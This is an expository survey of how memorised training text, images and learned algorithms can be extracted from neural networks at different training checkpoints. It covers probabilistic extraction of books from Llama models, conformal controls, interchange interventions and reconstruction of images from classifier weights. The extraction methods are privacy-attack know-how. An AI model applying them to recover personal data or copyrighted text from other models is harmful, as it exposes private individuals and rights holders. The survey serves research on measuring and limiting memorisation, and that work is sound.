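# Extracting memorised examples and learned algorithms from neural networks at different stages of training

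## What a model keeps from its training, and what it means to extract it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training sets those values from data. The trained network keeps some general methods. For example, a language model whose training text included many worked sums may be able to add numbers that appeared in none of them. The network also keeps some details from single items, such as a telephone number that appeared beside someone's name on one web page. Researchers who study extraction try to find out whether someone with a copy of the model can recover these methods and details, and whether this depends on when during training the developer saved the copy.

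Memorised examples and learned algorithms require different evidence. Anyone with the training data can check whether a recovered telephone number is correct. A method of adding may not appear anywhere in the data, and recovering it means describing what the network does when it adds. The line between the two is not always sharp. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of work on memorisation, call the usual opposition between memorising and generalising somewhat artificial, because nobody can say exactly where general patterns end and stored samples begin. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that later produces the right 31 digits may have memorised that text or done the multiplication.

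### How training changes a network

The adjustable numbers are the weights, also called parameters. A language model takes a stretch of text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly these predictions fit the data. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, so a confident wrong prediction costs far more than a hesitant one. Training looks for the weights θ that make the total loss over the training set as small as possible:

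$$\text{total loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_T$ are the tokens of the training text, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, assigns to each token given the ones before it.

Gradient descent carries out the search. At each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss on that batch, and moves the weight slightly in that direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Most programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep offsetting the shrinkage. The program periodically saves a copy of all the weights to disk, called a checkpoint. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to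 regard every model as a snapshot of a process that unfolds over time.

This procedure treats the telephone number and the sums the same way. The loss on the digits after the name is high until the weights carry some information about that number. The loss on the worked sums is high until the weights carry either the individual answers or a procedure that produces them all. To find out which, developers also measure the loss on held-out data, which are never used in a training step. A network that has stored only the answers to its training sums will do badly on held-out ones.

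### The stages of a language model's training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model trains on a very large general corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run from beginning to end at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The institute first trained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. It then used 100 billion tokens of selected material with a much larger share of mathematics, code and question answering, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents.

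The cooldown is the stage towards the end of pretraining when the learning rate falls, and it is more distinct in some schedules than in others. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, describe a schedule in which the rate climbs briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then drops to zero, typically over the last fifth. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually from an early peak, so no single step marks the start of a cooldown.

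Developers often change the data as the learning rate falls. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) calls this cooldown phase "annealing" and reports that the developers dropped all their lower-quality web text for it. Terms vary, and many developers speak of "mid-training", which *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places between pretraining and everything after it. Mid-training may or may not coincide with the fall in the learning rate. It is useful to distinguish the two changes when studying extraction, because an example seen when the learning rate is close to zero can hardly move the weights, whatever it contains, while a change of data determines which passages the model sees again.

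Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. Olmo 3's fine-tuning used sample responses to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Other organisations may fine-tune the same base model on their own records. A model can therefore memorise a telephone number from a customer file during fine-tuning, as well as from web pages earlier in training.

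### What an outsider may hold

Access to a model is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as being able to query a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model and read its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

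These labels do not settle how to classify access to different stages of training. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts checkpoints and training data as part of white-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box". It is clearer to state what the outsider has.

| Holding | For a memorised example | For a learned algorithm |
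|---|---|---|
| Query access | Prompt the model and read the reply; some services also return probabilities | Try new inputs, with no view of the steps behind the answers |
| Final weights | Compute the probability of any chosen passage, with no provider's filter in between | Read and change activations while the network runs |
| All checkpoints | Run the same test at each saved moment | Follow the procedure as it forms |

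Access to the training data is separate from access to the model. Without the data, an outsider may recover a plausible telephone number from the model but have no direct way to confirm that it was in the corpus.

Most outsiders have access to little of a model or its training materials. They can only query the most powerful models, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out. Other developers publish final weights but withhold most of what went into them. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) classed 27 of 41 selected releases as open-weight in this narrow sense, and the other 14 as also giving substantial access to training code and data. Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining are scarcer than final weights, a shortage that *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) calls a major challenge for studying pretraining.

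Some developers do release intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs, together with the data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers the major checkpoints, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) offers one from every major stage. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) recommends that developers publish the model from just before cooldown, arguing that this version is more useful for further training. For now, outsiders can directly observe the effect of training stage only in a fairly small group of openly developed models, and they have to infer from these what happens inside the leading commercial systems.

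### Memorisation, extraction, membership and overfitting

A model has memorised a training item when its weights hold information about that item beyond what general patterns would predict. Morris and colleagues measure this information by compression. A text to which a model gives probability $p$ can be encoded in about $-\log_2 p$ bits using that model, so the memorised information is the number of bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model that captures only the general patterns.

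If a person's home town determines the area code of their ten-digit telephone number, general patterns supply the first three digits and leave ten million possibilities for the other seven. A trained model that gives the true number a probability of one in a hundred thousand does a hundred times better than general patterns allow, so its weights hold about 6.6 of the roughly 23 bits needed to fix the seven digits. This figure depends on the reference model. If that model's own training data included the web page, the comparison will understate what the trained model has kept.

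Usynin and colleagues prefer a causal definition, due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. It asks how much better a training procedure $A$ does on item $i$ when the training set $S$ includes that item:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \mathbb{E}_{f \leftarrow A(S)}[M(f(x_i),y_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{f \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[M(f(x_i),y_i)]$$

Here $f$ is the trained network, $x_i$ the item's input, $y_i$ the correct output and $M$ a measure of performance such as accuracy. The averages are over many training runs, with the item included in the first term and left out in the second. The two definitions can give different results. If the telephone number appears on two web pages, removing one page changes little, so that page's causal score is low even though the weights may store the full number. The compression measure applies to a single finished model, which is usually all an outsider has.

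Extraction means recovering what the weights hold. For text, this requires getting the model to produce the passage. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore treat extraction as narrower than memorisation. Producing the passage does not by itself show that it came from the weights. If a prompt contains a telephone number and asks the model to repeat it, the model will succeed whether or not the number was in its training data. Morris and colleagues object more generally that people can coax a language model into producing almost any string. Cooper and colleagues reply that this objection applies only to careless tests, and that a sound test compares the passage with similar text that cannot have been in the training data.

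In membership inference, the investigator already has an item and wants to know whether it was in the training set. The answer can do harm even if the model outputs no training text. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the set reveals the diagnosis. A valid extraction proves that an item was in the training set, but a great deal of training data can't be extracted because it leaves no recoverable copy. The investigator also needs to decide in advance what counts as the same item. Cooper and colleagues treat near-duplicates as members, because a model trained on a number written with hyphens has in effect trained on the same number written with spaces.

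Overfitting is the gap between a model's average loss on training data and its higher average loss on held-out data. It describes the model as a whole. One telephone number among trillions of tokens makes no visible difference to either average, so a model can show almost no gap and still have memorised the number. Memorisation can even reduce held-out loss. In Feldman's theory, when data contains many rare kinds of example, some of which occur only once in the training set, a model that stores the single instance will do better on similar examples later. Usynin and colleagues conclude that overfitting and memorisation are distinct. A small gap therefore does not show that a model is free of personal data.

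### Why a failed extraction does not prove absence

The telephone number above has a probability of one in a hundred thousand. An investigator who always takes the model's most probable continuation will almost certainly see a different number. One who samples a thousand replies has about a 1% chance of seeing the right number, because the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$, is $1-(1-p)^n$. Reaching 95% would take about 300,000 attempts, and the investigator would still need some way to recognise the right number. A better prompt, perhaps the sentences that preceded the number on the original page, might raise the probability enormously without any change to the weights.

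Cooper and colleagues state that a well-designed test can limit how often it wrongly declares a passage memorised, but not how many memorised passages it misses. A failed extraction shows only that certain prompts, a certain way of sampling and a certain number of attempts did not work on one checkpoint. The firmest way to show that a model has not memorised the number is to check that neither it nor a near-duplicate was ever in the training data. Only someone with access to the full data can do this.

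### What would count as recovering an algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's premise as the idea that networks "learn parameters that implement neural algorithms". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide this kind of explanation into what the algorithm is and where in the network it runs. The "where" is typically a circuit, a subset of the network's components that together carry out the computation.

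If a network correctly adds pairs of numbers held out of its training data, it is doing more than reciting its training sums. But many procedures give the same totals, so correct answers alone cannot show which one the network uses. A proposed description of the procedure is credible only if it correctly predicts results that were not used to construct it. Biderman and colleagues ask that it predict when the model will succeed on unfamiliar inputs, when it will fail, and which interventions would change the result.

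Interventions provide a stricter test. Suppose someone proposes that a network adds two-digit numbers as schoolchildren do, units first and then tens with a carry, and that a certain group of activations holds the carry. Researchers can record those activations while the network computes 27 + 35, where the units produce a carry, and paste them in while it computes 21 + 34, where the units produce none. If the description is right, the network should now output 65 instead of 55, because the school method gives 65 when a carry is forced into the second sum. A network that had only stored the answer to each sum would not be expected to output 65. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents such swaps, called interchange interventions, as a key method for testing whether a network runs a proposed algorithm. With large networks the match is usually approximate, and researchers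 report the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the proposed algorithm and $i$ an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same result as applying the translated intervention to the algorithm. Earlier philosophers required only a mapping under which the system's state transitions match the algorithm's, and critics objected that with enough freedom in the mapping, almost anything would count as computing almost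 anything. Requiring the match to hold under interventions removes much of that freedom.

Méloux and colleagues caution that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests, so a successful recovery of an algorithm may show that a description works without showing that it is the only one that does. A failed search is also inconclusive, as it is for memorised telephone numbers, because the investigator may have proposed the wrong algorithm or looked in the wrong place. The investigator may also have searched the wrong checkpoint. In grokking, a network fits its training set long before it succeeds on unseen inputs, so an early copy of a network learning addition may contain no general method of adding.

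## Recovering training text by prompting a language model

The most common way to look for memorised text, called discoverable extraction, is to give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) count a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it when prompted with k tokens that directly precede it in the training data. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model produces the number when prompted with "My phone number is", the number is extractable with four words of context.

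### The test, step by step

A typical test goes as follows:

1. The investigator takes a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. The first 50 tokens become the prefix and the last 50 the suffix.
3. The investigator gives the model the prefix and nothing else.
4. The model continues for 50 tokens by greedy decoding, which means taking the likeliest token at every step.
5. The investigator compares the continuation with the suffix, and only an exact match counts as a success.

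Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in Carlini and colleagues' data, longer than a typical English sentence. Repeating the test on thousands of passages gives an extraction rate, the share that the model completes exactly. The test suits models that continue a text. Chat models tend to reply to a prompt instead, so extracting text from them takes other methods.

The investigator prompts the model with the 50 tokens that came before the target text on the original page. Someone looking for a stranger's telephone number would not normally have those tokens. The extraction rate is therefore better evidence of what the weights hold than of what an attacker without the training data could extract.

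### From a yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so each passage either passes or fails. In ordinary use, most language models sample instead, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities they have computed. The chance that one sample reproduces the whole suffix $s_1, \ldots, s_{50}$ is the product of the chances for its tokens:

$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{50} p_\theta(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

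The investigator can compute $q$ without sampling by feeding the model the entire passage and multiplying together the probability it assigns to each suffix token given the true tokens before it. This takes a single pass through the network but requires access to those probabilities.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turned this into a graded test. As with the telephone number in the previous section, $n$ independent samples include at least one exact copy with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. To reach a chosen probability $P$, the investigator needs

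$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-q)}$$

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in the tokens of a text over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. For these models, $q$ is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each taken at the step when the model fills in that token.

Suppose a model gives every token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9. The probability of sampling the whole suffix is then $q = 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so it takes about 580 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one exact copy. Greedy decoding returns the suffix every time, because a token with probability 0.9 is always the most likely one. For a 100-token suffix at the same per-token probability, greedy decoding still succeeds, but sampling takes about 113,000 attempts to reach the same 95% chance.

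Greedy decoding can also miss text that sampling finds easily. Suppose a model is almost certain of 49 tokens in a 50-token suffix, but gives the remaining token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong alternative 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token and fails every time. Sampling produces the exact suffix in about 40% of attempts, so six attempts give about a 95% chance of recovering it at least once. Two passages with the same greedy result can therefore differ greatly in how likely sampling is to extract them.

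The probability also depends on the sampling rule. Many studies use top-40 sampling, in which the model chooses only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step. If even one token of the suffix falls outside the top 40, $q$ is zero, even if the model assigns high probability to the other 49.

### Early results: model size, repetition and prompt length

In the first large demonstration, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without using training passages as prompts. They then searched the samples for memorised text. Text can be predictable without being memorised, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, so most of their filters compared GPT-2's predictions with a second measure. One such measure was how much zlib, an ordinary file compressor, could shrink the text. Text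 that GPT-2 predicted easily but zlib could not compress much was a good candidate. The team inspected 1,800 candidates and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 contained memorised training text, including 16 with contact details for private individuals.

One web page in GPT-2's training data listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. The team used these links to test how often text must be repeated before it can be extracted. In 10,000 samples, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, but not those that appeared 17 or 8 times. The smallest model, with less than a tenth as many parameters, reproduced none of the links.

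The 2022 study measured such effects systematically. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile, their 825-gigabyte training corpus. They found that the extraction rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of three quantities:

- **Model size.** A model with ten times as many parameters completed about 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
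- **Repetition.** The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the corpus, and did so much more often for passages that occurred hundreds of times.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

The researchers over-sampled repeated passages, so these percentages do not describe the corpus as a whole. When they drew 1,000-token passages at random and prompted the models with all but the last 50 tokens, the largest model completed about 7% of the passages and the smallest 4%. To check that larger models were not just better at guessing, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the over-sampled passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of what GPT-2 completed was number sequences, repeated tokens and common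 phrases.

Prompt length, unlike model size and repetition, can greatly affect how much text is recovered without any change to the weights. In the GPT-2 study, using greedy decoding, the model produced 25 correct digits of π when given "3.14159" and 799 when given "pi is 3.14159".

The effect of model size held in other model families, but the effect of repetition was less regular. In T5, a family of models that fill gaps in a text, passages repeated about 140 times were easier to recover than passages repeated somewhat more often, apparently because many of the easier ones were mostly blank space. Removing duplicates from a training corpus cut the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies, but did not help for the most repeated ones, perhaps because it missed near-copies. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model, whose developers had removed duplicates and changed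 the mix of sources, reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Size and repetition therefore help predict extraction within one model family and corpus, but they do not predict the rate for a new model trained on different data.

### Whole books from open-weight models

An average rate can hide very large differences between works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They slid a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed $q$ for the second half of every window, the suffix. They counted a suffix as extracted if $q$ was at least 0.1%, and measured the share of each book's characters that fell in at least one extracted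 suffix.

Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had an extraction rate of only about 0.6% on randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Even at a probability threshold of 50%, the extracted suffixes covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. At a threshold of 0.1%, the suffixes extracted from this model covered less than 2% of most of the books, and most of the other models had memorised less.

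High coverage means that the model can supply each piece of a book when given the piece before it. The model may still be unable to write out the book from start to finish, since one wrong token may lead it away from the original text. The researchers tested this separately and recovered a nearly exact copy of the Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B by starting with the first few words. Half of the 200 books were a random sample and the researchers chose the other half, including many popular titles, so the results do not estimate how much of Books3 as a whole the models memorised. The results also do not show that the copy in Books3 was the only source, since popular books circulate on the web in quotations, excerpts and unauthorised copies.

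The 0.1% threshold was deliberately cautious. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix had a probability near the threshold. In one of these books, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no other suffix reached even $10^{-15}$. This suggested that much lower probabilities might still be evidence of memorisation, but it did not establish where to set the threshold.

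### Comparing with text the model has never seen

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues used measurements to decide what counts as extracting memorised text. They began with tests that are clearly invalid, such as asking a chat model to repeat a passage given in the prompt. The model succeeded on 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written later, so success on this test is not evidence of memorisation.

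A more serious method uses a computer search to find a short string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. If the string is shorter than the sentence, the sentence counts as memorised. Cooper and colleagues used a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The Brunson prompt contained several words from the remark. Finding a shorter prompt is therefore not evidence that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

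Their remedy is to run the same procedure on two sets of passages. The candidates are passages known or suspected to be from the training data. The controls are passages that the model cannot have seen but that resemble the candidates in source, format and length. The model may still predict a control well because the passage is formulaic or the prompt gives too much away, so a candidate's score is evidence of memorisation only if it is higher than the controls' scores.

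For Wikipedia, the researchers took 5,000 candidate passages from entries dated between 2021 and the end of 2023, which were in the training data of the open model OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. Given a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced the 10-token suffix for 7.54% of the candidates under greedy decoding. The false-positive rate calculated from the controls was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The only control that the model reproduced at this length contained older text that had been in the training data.

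#### The conformal test and its guarantee

When scores are probabilities instead of passes and fails, the researchers use a conformal test, a statistical method based on ranks. For a candidate $s$ and controls $W_1$ to $W_N$, it computes

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

and declares $s$ memorised if $\hat{p}(s)$ is no greater than a false-positive rate $\alpha$ chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls and $\alpha$ at 0.1%, the candidate must score strictly higher than the fifth-highest control.

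The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the model never saw the candidate, and the candidate was drawn in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the top five is therefore 5 in 5,001, or just under 0.1%, and ties can only lower the chance of a false claim. This holds for any score distribution, but $N$ controls cannot support a false-positive rate below 1 in $N+1$.

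To meet the resulting threshold, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95, because many unseen passages have easily guessed endings of that length, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the expected false positives, the researchers estimated that 1.06% of candidates were memorised using short suffixes and 2.64% using long ones. The model reproduces more text in the shorter test, but the results are weaker evidence of memorisation.

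The guarantee of a 0.1% false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tested 5,000 unseen passages would expect about five false claims. The rate is also an average over the controls that the researchers might have drawn. For any particular draw, the true rate may be somewhat higher than 0.1%, though it stays below about 0.18% in 95% of draws.

The larger worry is that the controls may not be comparable to the candidates. An entry dated 2024 may describe people and events that are absent from the training data of a model trained in 2023, which would make it harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorisation. The threshold would then be too low, and the test would classify too many candidates as memorised. Controls that contain older text cause the opposite error. The researchers found 12 of these among their 5,000 controls, and removing them raised the estimated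 memorised share from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

#### Thresholds for single books

The conformal guarantee does not apply to measuring how much of one particular book a model has memorised, because the book is not sampled from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each of four books from Books3 with a later book by the same author. They removed quotations from the later book, took the highest probability of any remaining 50-token suffix, and rounded it up to a power of ten to set the threshold. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in the model's training data.

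| Book in the training data | Later book used for comparison | Threshold, Llama 3.1 70B | Threshold, Llama 3.1 8B | Share of book memorised by the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | $10^{-22}$ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-31}$ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-36}$ | 31.3% |
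| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-26}$ | Almost none |

A probability of $10^{-21}$ can indicate memorisation, because 50 tokens of original prose can continue in a vast number of ways, and no passage in the later book, which the model had not seen, scored higher. Claims about passages just above the threshold deserve some caution, because they rest on a comparison with that single book. Most of the result does not depend on them, since the memorised share of *The Da Vinci Code* was still 55.6% with a threshold 100,000 times higher. *Killer Instinct* is a useful check, because it was in the training data but its scores looked just like those of the unseen book.

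### Memorised but out of practical reach

A suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ samples to produce with 95% confidence, which at a thousand samples a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it scores above the threshold set by unseen text and a fixed procedure can produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

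A passage can meet either condition without the other. A 10-token ending with a probability of 0.5 will usually appear within a few samples, but so will the endings of many passages that were not in the training data, so its appearance is not evidence of memorisation. The 70B model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book could be extracted with 100,000 samples. Allowing up to five token edits raised that share to 18.7%.

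How much text can be extracted also depends on the method. Beam search tracks several promising continuations at once instead of committing to one token at a time. Using about as much computation as drawing 20 samples per passage, it recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, including some text that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts.

The difference matters most for someone who can only send queries, because they must wait for the model to produce the passage. Someone with the weights and a copy of the passage can compute its probability directly, however small, and compare it with the threshold. They can therefore tell that a passage was in the training data even when nobody could realistically get the model to write it out.

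### Why each checkpoint needs its own threshold

The same reasoning applies when comparing two models, or two checkpoints of one model. As training proceeds, a model usually gets better at predicting text, even text it has never seen. Suppose an early checkpoint gives each token of an unseen passage a probability of 0.30 and a later one gives 0.35. Over 50 tokens, the passage becomes more than 2,000 times as probable, although neither checkpoint has memorised it. If the same threshold is used for both checkpoints, this improvement could look like growing memorisation.

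The book thresholds show how large such differences can be. Both Llama models in the table come from the same family, but for *We Were Eight Years in Power* the larger model gave unseen text a probability as high as $10^{-24}$, while the smaller one gave it at most $10^{-36}$. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one would miss passages to which the smaller model gives a far higher probability than it gives to any unseen text.

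Cooper and colleagues scored the same Wikipedia candidates and controls with three sizes of OLMo 2, setting a separate threshold for each model to give the same false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the memorised share was 2.74% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 3.68% for 13 billion and 3.70% for 32 billion. The difference between the two larger models was too small to distinguish from chance. At a rate of 10%, it was clear, with 19.8% for the 13-billion model and 23.2% for the 32-billion model. Model size is therefore still linked to memorisation under this stricter method, but the strength of the link depends on the false-positive rate the researcher accepts.

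To compare checkpoints fairly, a researcher can follow the same plan, keeping the candidates, controls and false-positive rate fixed and computing a new threshold from each checkpoint's scores on the controls. The controls must be absent from the training data up to the last checkpoint tested, since a passage that is new to an early checkpoint may have become training data by a later one. To test whether a passage can be extracted in practice, the researcher also needs a probability limit that is the same for every checkpoint. For a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples, a passage needs a probability of about 0.00003 per sample, however well the checkpoint predicts unseen text.

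## Recovering training images from classifiers and image generators

Researchers have recovered training images from both classifiers and image generators. A classifier only assigns images to categories, so an attacker has to reconstruct the training images from its weights. With an image generator, an attacker can look for copies of training images among its outputs. Theoretical work suggests that longer training makes images harder to recover from classifiers, whereas experiments consistently find that image generators begin copying only after long training. The evidence on image generators is much stronger.

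### Why a classifier's weights can encode its training images

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that sort images into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. A network with weights $\theta$ computes a single number $\Phi(\theta; x)$ from an image $x$, and its sign determines the class. Each training image $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, so the product $q_i = y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ is positive when the network classifies the image correctly.

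The loss for each image is $\log(1 + e^{-q_i})$, which shrinks as $q_i$ grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights even after the network classifies every image correctly. At each step, image $i$ contributes a change proportional to

$$\frac{y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)}{1 + e^{q_i}}$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \Phi$ is the gradient, a list of how much the output would change with each weight. The factor $1/(1+e^{q_i})$ is about 0.12 for an image with $q_i = 2$ and 0.000045 for one with $q_i = 10$. Late in training, almost all the change in the weights comes from the images the network classifies least confidently.

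The accumulated changes eventually dwarf the random values that the weights started from. Haim and colleagues relied on a theorem that makes this precise for certain networks, those in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, further training turns its weights towards a candidate solution of a maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that keep every $q_i$ at 1 or more. At such a point, after rescaling, the weights satisfy

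$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients at the $n$ training images. The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is zero for every image whose $q_i$ is above the minimum, so only images on the margin, those with the lowest $q_i$, contribute to the sum. We can't expect an attack based on this equation to recover any others.

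### Searching for images that fit the weights

Someone with the final weights knows $\theta$ and can compute $\Phi$, but does not know the images or their coefficients. Haim and colleagues searched for both at once:

1. They created twice as many candidate images as there were training images, filled them with random noise, and assigned half to each class.
2. They computed the weighted sum of gradients at the candidates and measured its squared distance from the network's actual weights.
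3. They added a penalty for negative coefficients and another for pixel values outside the valid range.
4. They adjusted the candidates and coefficients 100,000 times to reduce the total.

This might work because, by a rough count, there are more equations than unknowns. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so 500 images contain about 1.5 million unknowns. The main network in these experiments had about 4.1 million weights, and each weight gives one equation. With more than about 1,300 images, the unknowns would outnumber the equations.

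The researchers trained one network on 500 photographs of animals and vehicles and another to sort 500 handwritten digits into odd and even. From each they recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but easy to match to the originals. Simpler methods did much worse. Searching for an image that produced an extreme output gave blurry averages of a class, and looking at the patterns in the networks' first layers revealed only three or four that resembled training images.

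These results do not show that an attacker, who would not have the original images, could pick out the genuine ones among the candidates. The researchers ran the search 100 times with different settings, producing 100,000 candidates for each network, many of them noise. They then used the real training set to find the best matches, and averaged several candidates that lay close to the same training image.

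The researchers demonstrated the attack on at most 1,000 training images, and recovery became harder as the training set grew. They also gave the first layer unusually small starting weights. With ordinary ones, they tried training sets of only 10 and 50 images and got poorer reconstructions. The attack still worked when some of the theorem's assumptions did not hold, such as when they trained on small batches or added constant terms to the hidden layers. The theorem also covers convolutional networks, a common design for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture, but the researchers did not get the attack to work on them.

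*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes several later studies. Buzaglo and colleagues extended the attack to more than two classes and to other loss functions. Loo and colleagues developed an attack that recovers the images used to fine-tune a model, but their proof assumes an infinitely wide network and data that lie exactly on a sphere. Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran proved that a related attack succeeds under restrictive assumptions, including one-dimensional data. Runkel and colleagues found that the starting noise strongly affects the result, and that the search can produce plausible images that were never in the training set.

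### Many datasets fit the same weights

Refael and colleagues showed that the equation does not identify a unique training set, even when the weights satisfy it exactly. Take a classifier with two inputs and no hidden layer, so that $\Phi(\theta; x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. Its gradient with respect to the weights is simply the input $x$. If the training set consists of the points (1, 1) and (1, −1), both labelled +1, with coefficients of 1/2, the weights are

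$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1) = (1, 0)$$

A training set containing only the point (1, 0), with a coefficient of 1, gives the same weights. In both cases, every point has an output of exactly 1 and so lies on the margin. You cannot tell from the weights which dataset produced them. The points (1, 100) and (1, −100) would also give these weights, as would any two points placed symmetrically above and below (1, 0).

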